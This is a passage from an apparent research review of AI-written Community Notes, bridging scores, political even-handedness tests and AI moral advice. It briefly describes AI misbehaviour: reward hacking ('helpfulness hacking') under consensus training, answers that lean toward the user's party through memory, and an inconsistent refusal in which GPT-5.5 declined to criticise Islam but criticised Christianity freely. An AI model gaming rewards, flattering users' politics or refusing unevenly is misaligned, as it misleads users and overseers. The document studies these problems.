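| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.55 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1.00 for left raters and 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.20 for right raters, which matches their actual ratings. Bridging publishes B and not A. Twitter's previous rule would have done the opposite, because it published any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful.

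In this example, the score is the average of the two sides' approval, minus μ. The 20 right-wing raters count for as much as the 80 left-wing ones, which would not happen if a reward model pooled everyone's judgements. But neither side has a complete veto. A note that pleased 100% of the left and 60% of the right would also score 0.55, although a rule based on the less satisfied side would rank it below Note B. X also filters out notes whose early support is sharply one-sided, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

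Real data are much sparser. In the pilot, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer. The system therefore looks for small numbers that predict the ratings well, and it penalises large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint numbers. Suppose only left-wing raters have judged a note, and their ratings average 0.6 above μ. The system could attribute this to the note's helpfulness or to its viewpoint, and the penalty is smallest when it attributes 0.1 to helpfulness and 0.5 to viewpoint. The note therefore stays far below 0.40 until people on the right approve of it too.

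The system also runs twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with people who have written too many poor notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters. The filters help keep out careless or malicious raters, but they can also remove careful raters who often disagree with the consensus.

### Whether bridging selects better notes

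Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys that showed Twitter users a misleading post, either alone or with a note. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to choose among several methods, so the 41% may be too high. In a second survey four months later, which included some notes that did not qualify for publication, the reduction was 26% and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

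Compared with the other methods, bridging also raised the perceived helpfulness of the chosen notes by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked in four steps:

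1. **Research.** Grok-4-fast, a model that can search both X and the web, gathered evidence. Its instructions asked for sources from the left, centre and right.
2. **Decision.** GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note. It judged that 29.0% of posts didn't need one and that 6.9% had too little evidence.
3. **Writing.** GPT-5-mini wrote a note of up to 280 characters with at least one source.
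4. **Checks.** Automatic filters looked for invalid links, excessive length and opinionated wording.

The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts, and 42,521 raters rated the two sets of notes 108,169 times. X labels AI notes, so raters knew which notes were AI-written. The table shows the average share of ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
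|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher, but only by about 6 percentage points on the right, compared with 11 on the left and 13 in the centre. The gaps are slightly smaller among posts with both kinds of note.

Li and Bakker also estimated how the advantage varied with a rater's viewpoint, v, after allowing for some raters being more generous than others. On the scale from 0 to 1, their estimate is

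AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

This gives an advantage of about 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 or 0, but only 0.01 for one at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55, it predicts that raters prefer human notes. A curve like this is least reliable at the extremes, but it suggests that the AI notes had little or no advantage among firmly right-wing raters, which the simple averages partly hide.

Despite these ratings, X published only 13.1% of the AI notes, against 18.0% of the human notes, partly because AI notes often came later. AI writers can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings. The median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes. The scoring method keeps a note's score close to zero until it has enough ratings, which puts late notes at a disadvantage.

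The researchers tried several ways to make the comparison fairer.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Published, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Published, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Published, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

With similar exposure, AI and human notes were about equally likely to appear. The last row is the best evidence of an AI advantage because the same people judged both kinds of note, but the advantage is small given that a note needs a score of about 0.40 to be published. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases. In another comparison, which used X's own scores and weighted every post equally, the AI notes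 scored higher only 46% of the time.

The AI writer avoided bad notes more clearly than it produced outstanding ones. Based on raters' verdicts, X marked 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI had a higher publication rate than 78% of the volunteers who had written at least 30 notes, so it surpassed the typical experienced writer but not the best ones. The study did not test it against the best human note on each post.

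The reasons raters gave may explain why the AI notes did well. On average, raters praised the sources in 58% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51% for human notes. They called the notes argumentative or biased in 15% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 22% for human notes. They were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect. Nobody independently checked the notes' accuracy, so the study shows that raters liked the AI notes more but not whether those notes were more accurate.

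The AI writer's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters who criticized an AI note called it unnecessary 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took jokes or personal opinions literally.

### Why a larger study found the opposite

R Street Institute's study seems to contradict these publication rates. It covered 24 AI writers and all human writers from September 2025 to March 2026, and found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes.

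Most of the difference comes from the human notes. R Street Institute compared AI notes with 392,451 human notes on any subject, while Li and Bakker used only human notes on posts that their AI writer had also chosen. X published 18.0% of those, twice the rate for human notes in general. AI writers see posts that users have already flagged, and Li and Bakker's system then skipped those with weak evidence. Notes on the remaining posts probably have a better chance of being published, whoever writes them. Volunteers can also write about obscure posts, where few people will rate the note.

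The AI writers also differed. Li and Bakker tested one system, and R Street Institute found wide variation among the 24 AI writers. X currently lets AI writers with higher success rates submit more notes, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. This may raise the AI average.

R Street Institute also reports a "verdict success rate", the share of notes judged helpful among those that got a final verdict. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This measure doesn't count a note as a failure just because too few people rated it. But it also leaves out notes that the filter blocked for one-sided support, which are the ones that most clearly failed to win over both sides.

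Li and Bakker's study is therefore the better guide to whether AI writes better notes, because it compares notes on the same posts. R Street Institute's study is more useful for judging how AI writers perform in practice, including their choice of posts. It found that X published 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects and 5.7% of human ones, but some of that difference may come from AI writers choosing posts on which agreement was easier to reach.

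### What made the AI notes successful

Neither study shows that training on comparisons produced the AI notes' success. Li and Bakker used existing commercial models without training them further. Their instructions to the models included writing notes that "would be approved helpful by people with different viewpoints". The system had no access to existing notes or ratings. Its developers spent about a month improving the instructions by reading its output and looking for repeated mistakes, so human judgement shaped the notes, but not through a reward.

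The developers' own training may well have taught the commercial models to write clearly and neutrally. Neither study separates that effect from the effects of web search, the instructions or the choice of posts. The operators and methods behind most of the 24 AI writers in R Street Institute's data are unknown.

X's own AI writer is more complicated. According to Miller and colleagues, its open-source software includes prompts and code for training models, and X uses several models to avoid wasting raters' time. If any of these models learned from past ratings, people's judgements may have helped to select the notes. But choosing which notes to submit is different from training the model that writes them. The Habermas Machine's reward model similarly chose among drafts without changing the model that wrote them.

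The evidence shows that AI text can win approval across much of the political spectrum. Training on such approval requires this, because a model can only learn to write more notes that win it if it sometimes writes them already.

### Training on a predicted bridging score

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training of this kind under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The team included Li, Bakker and members of X's staff. Their method would have three steps:

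1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of rater would judge a new note.
2. The scoring formula turns the predictions into an expected value of iₙ, the note's bridging score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write notes with high expected scores.

Like the 2022 system for writing group statements, RLCF would predict different people's reactions separately before combining them. Its bridging formula would combine the predictions into a consensus reward, based on millions of ratings from volunteers rather than from a small group of paid raters.

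Such training might make a model good at writing notes that look neutral and well sourced but are false. The researchers who proposed it call this "helpfulness hacking", which is a form of overoptimisation.

The model might also settle on bland wording. Suppose one draft says a claim is false, and the reward model predicts that 95% of the left and 45% of the right will approve. A second draft says only that officials have found no evidence for the claim, and predicted approval is 80% on each side. With μ at 0.25, as before, the drafts score 0.45 and 0.55. Training would favour the second wording even if officials had disproved the claim.

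Li and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- Only people would rate notes, and AI and human notes would compete under the same rules.
- The reward would include something for new styles and approaches, so that the model did not repeat one safe formula.
- AI tools would help raters check sources. One AI could criticise a note while another defended it, leaving the decision to the rater.
- X would group near-identical notes and ask people to rate only a few different ones, because AI could otherwise produce more notes than raters can handle.

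Keeping human raters in charge protects the programme's claim to speak for its community, but does less to protect accuracy. If a model has learned which false statements both sides tend to miss, the same community may approve them, much as the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved wrong answers. Help with checking sources addresses this problem more directly, as would having independent experts verify a random sample of published notes.

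No published work appears to have trained a note writer on a bridging score. The nearest example is *LLUMI* (2026), which trained a model to write supportive replies in mental health forums on Reddit. It used DPO on pairs of comments from the same discussion, treating the comment with better votes as preferred. This trains the model on a community's judgements, but a vote total doesn't show whether the voters usually disagree with each other. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for learning to judge scientific work from large-scale community signals.

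To test whether RLCF works, researchers could give the same evidence to two copies of a model, one trained on predicted bridging scores and one only prompted. They could then assign flagged posts to the copies at random and compare the bridging scores and accuracy of the notes. If the trained copy's notes had higher scores but were no more accurate, the training would have taught the model to please both sides without informing them better.

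### Corrections that never appear

A note can be accurate, neutral and well sourced and still fail because one side rejects it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of vote counts changing on the Associated Press website and presented them as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none won enough agreement to appear.

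DiResta reports that well-supported corrections often fail to appear when the subject is intensely partisan. Notes can also stay hidden because too few people have rated them. R Street Institute found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still listed as needing more ratings, a category that includes both notes with too few ratings and notes blocked for one-sided support.

AI writers also have trouble finding evidence. DiResta, who built one for the 2026 US midterm elections, reports that many state and local government websites block automated visitors. If an election office has answered a rumour on a blocked site, the AI writer can't use that answer until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it on a site the AI can access.

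Organised groups can also use the agreement requirement to suppress notes. In the earlier example, 16 of the 20 right-wing raters approved of Note B. If 13 more people with right-wing rating histories called it unhelpful, the right's approval would fall to 48% and the score to 0.39, just below the threshold, although about 71% of all raters would still find the note helpful. It would take 49 hostile raters on the larger left-wing side to have the same effect. X's filters make this harder by excluding raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but it is still possible.

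Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters may also have changed the result. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and one other.

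Leaving a disputed claim without a note favors the claim when it is false, because readers see it and not the correction. Consensus is therefore a worse standard for facts than for values. When a group is divided over assisted dying, a system can decline to take a side and leave the moral question open. But if it also declines when one side wrongly believes that officials rigged an election, it helps that false belief persist.

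The usual alternative is to let experts decide, but a correction also has to persuade people. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. Bridging was designed for this problem, and in the Twitter surveys the notes it selected changed the views of both parties by similar amounts. X could keep bridging for Community Notes and show expert corrections under a separate label when raters can't agree. Readers would then see the evidence without any suggestion that both sides had accepted it.

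### A few writers behind many notes

Many diverse raters judge the notes, but a small number of AI accounts write a growing share of them. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, a news site. R Street Institute had put the share written by all AI accounts at 13.9% for the period from September 2025 to March 2026. DiResta reported that by October, X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme.

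Raters still decide which of these notes appear, and Keith Coleman, the X executive responsible for the programme, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. But writers decide which posts to examine and what evidence to present. Bridging can filter out slanted notes but can't correct a false claim that no writer chose to address. When X runs both the main writers and the scoring system, it has a large influence over which notes are offered and how they are chosen.

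Volunteers may also lose interest if AI writers reach most popular posts first, a risk that Li and colleagues raised in their proposal. That would remove people who understand jokes, local events and breaking news better than the AI writers do. R Street Institute found no decline in volunteer writing up to March 2026. Volunteers were still writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, but AI then wrote only about an eighth of new notes.

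## Political questions and equal treatment of both sides

People on the left and the right can both approve of a fact-checking note because it corrects a factual claim, but they won't both approve of an essay arguing for stricter gun laws, because its purpose is to argue for one side. A consensus reward would penalize the essay, and a reward based on one party's outlook would favor either this essay or its opposite, but not both. Some developers therefore aim for equal treatment. Their models may write a one-sided essay as long as they would write one for the other side with the same effort and care.

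### Mirror-image requests

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, test for covert political bias, meaning differences in tone, emphasis or effort that favour one side but are hard to notice in any single answer. They check for equal treatment with 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask a model to describe each topic as good and as bad, in five wordings, for a total of 1,000 requests.

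In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Islam and then Christianity. It declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offered to criticise particular practices instead, and attributed harms to extremist movements and some governments. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from covering up abuse to political authoritarianism, and attributed them to the religion's own teachings and institutions. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself, but comparing them shows that the model criticised Christianity much more freely.

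Two AI judges score the answers. One compares the two answers in each pair and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as hedging only the facts that help one side. Its grades produce the Sentiment Consistency score. The other grades each answer separately on how fully it did what the user asked, and those grades produce the Helpfulness Consistency score.

A model has to do well on both scores because each is easy to raise alone. A model that hedges every answer treats the sides alike but isn't helpful, while one that adopts whatever slant the user asks for is helpful but may manipulate readers toward either side.

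The name Helpfulness Consistency is misleading because the score is an average and doesn't measure whether the two sides get equal help. Suppose the three possible grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%. A model that helps fully with left-wing requests but only partly with right-wing ones would score 75%, higher than the 50% for a model that helps partly with both.

### Training for balance

Phan and colleagues' training method has four steps:

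1. **Choose topics.** A language model went through about 1,000 subjects on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 with a clear left–right divide in US politics.
2. **Write requests.** Half of the 1,000 training requests ask how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The other half are neutral and simply say "Tell me about" a topic.
3. **Mark the two ends.** For each neutral request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Its instructions ruled out false claims in both.
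4. **Reward answers.** For one-sided requests, a judge grades helpfulness, and the reward runs from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a full answer. For neutral requests, a judge places the answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward for balance is multiplied by a reward for substance.

The table shows the rewards for answers to a neutral request.

| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
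|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A slightly slanted answer that informs the user earns more than a balanced one that avoids the subject, so hedging is a poor strategy.

The training scores each answer separately, without directly comparing mirror-image answers, and relies on a shared standard to make the treatment equal. For the two religions, the helpfulness reward would push a model to criticise Islam as freely as Christianity. Refusing both requests would be just as consistent but would earn a lower reward. The method therefore favours models that attack a religion when a user asks them to, although people disagree about whether they should.

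With GPT-5.5 as the test judge, training greatly improved Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Three other AI judges also gave the trained model the highest average score. Instructions alone worked less well than training. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose to 50.8% but Helpfulness Consistency fell to 52.4%.

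The trained model's own policy preferences still leaned left. They moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that places Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. A model can treat both sides' requests alike and still favor one side when it has to choose a policy itself.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and present several perspectives when there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) adds that Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its principles, calls for treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. These rules apply to Anthropic's own products. Others who build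 on Claude can set it up to reflect their own values, so a political party could still give it a single political leaning.

Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that match written character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also gives Claude standing instructions, but it has not published how much the training and the instructions each contribute.

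Anthropic's 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models had their standing instructions during the test, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

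The company's later scores are higher but come with less detail. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, gives 99% for three newer models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the Anthropic pages it checked don't give the number of pairs behind the 99% score, the model that graded them or the margin of error. The website ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and outside AI judges found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from 82% to 100%.

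A high score on one test of even-handedness doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Opus 4.7 scored 95% in Anthropic's evaluation. Phan and colleagues gave it 90% on Anthropic's public requests and 39.3% on their own measure of slanted writing. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the more dimensions a test covers, the less likely a model is to count as even-handed.

According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's published test instead scores single answers for five kinds of bias, and its Model Spec sets out neutrality goals under the heading "Seek the truth together". Scoring single answers can detect a model that volunteers its own opinions, but it could easily miss the unequal treatment of the two religions, which shows only when answers are compared.

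### AI judges in place of partisans

All these tests of equal treatment rely mainly on AI judges. Phan and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that nobody has to label which answers lean left or right. Anthropic tried human graders in a similar test and found that they agreed with each other 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time. The company concluded that models were more consistent than people.

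Two models may agree, though, because they share an undetected slant, so their consistency doesn't establish their accuracy. Human agreement would be lower if Democrats and Republicans disagreed about which answers were fair, and that disagreement would matter. Anthropic's account doesn't give the graders' politics, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

AI judges also apply different standards of equal treatment. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

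Left-wing and right-wing raters on Community Notes both favoured AI notes on average, which is the closest evidence that both sides can prefer the same AI text. But those notes corrected factual claims, and people may judge an answer about abortion or taxes differently. A direct test would show the same answers to Democrats and Republicans and ask each group which way each answer leans. Their ratings would be evidence of what their communities find fair, not of what is true. Committed partisans might see even a neutral answer as hostile, so similar complaints from both sides could be a better sign of neutrality than praise from one.

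### When answers adapt to the user

ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it answers, so it may treat two people differently even if it treats two requests equally in a test on a fresh account. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of this effect by researchers at Princeton University.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension asked each person's account the same political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which weren't told which answers used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

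Asking twice under each setting matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose answers with and without memory differ by 0.6 points on average, while repeated answers under the same setting differ by 0.5. Memory would then account for only 0.1 points. The researchers found a similar difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, although the researchers never told ChatGPT which party that was. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, as their sources and tone hardly changed.

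The researchers conclude that personalised answers are more slanted, but the 0.12 figure only shows that memory changes the slant. An answer can become more balanced by moving towards the user's party. When a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for, the answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan, the rating went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on.

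The results are preliminary and the average effect is small, but a slight lean could matter if many voters relied on chatbots. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. People were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests such as judicial races, where they may have little other information.

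The memory feature could produce the lean without any training on preferences, so the audit doesn't show that such training caused it. But the lean resembles sycophancy, and a reward based on each user's approval could strengthen it. Adapting answers to the reader works well for taste in fiction, but in politics it can give two neighbours different impressions of the same candidate.

### False balance

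The main objection to equal treatment is that it can misrepresent the evidence. If one side claims that human activity is warming the planet and the other denies it, two equally persuasive answers would suggest that scientists are evenly divided.

Defenders can reply that equal treatment means applying the same standards to both sides, which leads to unequal conclusions when one side has better evidence. Anthropic's rules fit this reply, because they call for accuracy on every topic but for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. Phan and colleagues likewise say that a strong opinion isn't necessarily biased and that their training should not change consensus positions.

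Their reward doesn't fully live up to this. For neutral requests, it is highest at the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, regardless of the evidence. If the judge places the most accurate account slightly left of the midpoint, that account scores 6, while a less accurate one at the midpoint scores 12. The ban on false claims in the reference answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an answer can still mislead by giving a weak argument as much space as a strong one. Phan and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left, which they see as a reason to correct the lean afterwards. That correction might undo some of the gain in truthfulness, and the paper's main tests don't measure accuracy.

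Keeping factual questions separate would reduce the problem, as it would with a consensus reward. The reward for equal treatment would then apply to whether to tax carbon, but not to what causes warming. Some election questions, such as those about registration deadlines and voting locations, need no balancing. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now gives this information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials.

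### Deciding what is contested

Somebody also has to decide which questions get equal treatment. Phan and colleagues left this to Wikipedia's editors and a language model, which kept only topics that divide the American left and right. This method doesn't ensure equal treatment for a view that both parties reject, even if most people in another country hold it.

The pairs involve value judgements too. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. Asking how bad each is doesn't produce mirror-image requests, because many conservatives who deny that racism is systemic would still agree that racism is bad. Someone might also defend treating Islam more cautiously than Christianity in the United States because Muslims are a minority there. A supporter of equal treatment could answer that the model should then apply the same caution to every religious minority, and a test could check whether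 it does.

Equal treatment still has value despite these choices, since any other target also requires someone to decide which outlooks count. Anthropic and Phan's group have published their test topics, so critics can challenge particular pairs. Anthropic suggests future tests could weight topics by public opinion. That would make the selection less arbitrary, but it would give little weight to injustices that most people don't yet notice.

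### Comparing models with human advocates

None of these studies compares a model with human writers, so they can't show that a model treats the two sides more equally than the best person could. Equal treatment would also be a weak standard by itself, because a writer could meet it with equally bad essays for both sides.

A more useful test would ask skilled conservative and liberal writers to argue both sides of a question, with conservatives judging the conservative essays and liberals judging the liberal ones. Suppose the best conservative writer scores 8 out of 10 for the conservative essay and 5 for the liberal one, and the best liberal writer does the reverse. A model that scores 7 for both would average more than either writer's 6.5, but each side would still prefer the essay by its own best writer.

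Training on comparisons might close that gap. Conservatives would compare conservative essays and liberals would compare liberal ones, producing two reward models instead of one pooled reward. Each group would judge only how well an essay argued for that group's side, so the two groups wouldn't have to agree about gun control. Phan and colleagues' training used AI judges' scores rather than people's comparisons, so it did not test this.

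## Moral advice compared with that of ethicists

Researchers have compared models with skilled human writers on everyday moral advice, but not in tests of political balance. In several studies, people rated AI advice about as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. These ratings don't show whether the advice was better, which later studies have tried to determine by assessing the reasoning itself.

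### A newspaper ethicist and two models

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* magazine column The Ethicist. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 American raters rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. Nobody had told the raters that some of the advice came from an AI, but they could often identify it. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of the difference in ratings.

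The title of the researchers' 2024 preprint said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist. The title of the version published in 2025 is more careful, saying that the AI "rivals" an expert in "perceived moral expertise".

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and included expert raters in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release, so it could not have memorised Appiah's answers, a risk they see in the GPT-4o study. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to make its style similar to his. Some raters scored single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4's averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be chance. Other raters chose between GPT-4's answer and Appiah's.

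| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Online panel | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| All | 57% |

Of the three groups, only the online panel had a clear preference. Just 11 experts made these choices, so the margin of error for the share choosing the AI runs from about a third to three-quarters. The experts may have had a preference in either direction that the study was too small to detect.

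In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to letting crowds decide, because raters who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. A larger expert panel would address this objection, but ethicists also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of one. Appiah is also only one ethicist, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about whether other advice surpasses his.

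### What raters respond to

Raters' verdicts depend partly on who they think wrote the advice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when it had no label and 46.8% of the time when they knew its source. The advice was identical, so the label lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar bias using two old GPT-3.5 models. Participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a justification 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with justifications they believed the AI had written, whether or not it had. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with justifications the AI had actually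 written than with those people had written.

Style matters as well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without naming the source. The participants rated GPT-4's higher, but university undergraduates had written the human evaluations, a much lower standard than Appiah. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to how GPT-4 wrote. Style may also have helped participants recognise GPT-4's text, since about 80% of them later identified it more than half the time, according to The Psychologist. Meincke's group tried to match style, but they accept that their participants judged the advice's substance and delivery together.

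Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* points out that people do not always recognise good advice, which makes their ratings weak evidence of moral expertise. Readers in the earlier experiments on flattery also gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were in the right. None of this shows that the AI's advice was worse.

### A marking scheme for moral reasoning

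*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assessed models' reasoning instead of whether people liked their conclusions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

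Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, which cover identifying what matters morally, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. The expert gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A second expert reviewed each rubric.

A perfect response meets every positive criterion and no negative one. Suppose a rubric had three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3. A response that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%.

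The rubrics don't require a particular conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good essays defending opposite choices, and the two sets had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. Such rubrics suit contested questions because people who reject an essay's conclusion can still agree that the essay covers what matters.

The main test applied the rubrics to the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations. The best model scored 65% on weighing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27%. In one case, Gemini's reasoning omitted the risk that relying on an AI chess tutor could stunt students' independent thinking and so hurt their results in upcoming tournaments.

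Some low scores may reflect what the models wrote down rather than what they could work out. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote out longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to meet the criteria. For the commercial models, the researchers generally saw only summaries of the reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' scores on their benchmark and on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. This evidence is indirect because those preferences cover all kinds of requests, but it suggests that pleasing users is different from satisfying philosophers' criteria.

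The experts' essays are the closest thing to a human comparison, but their scores are hard to interpret. If 0 is the worst score and 1 the best, the essays did about as well as the average model. But the formula as printed runs from −1 to 1, where a score of 0.53 means getting about three-quarters of the weight right. The essays were also only about 500 words each.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

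Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers' rubrics listed everything a good analysis might contain, but the models wrote open-ended answers, which can be good without mentioning every relevant point. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The benchmark's judge, a language model, then checked how much of each philosopher's rubric appeared in the one a model had written.

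| Model | Expert rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
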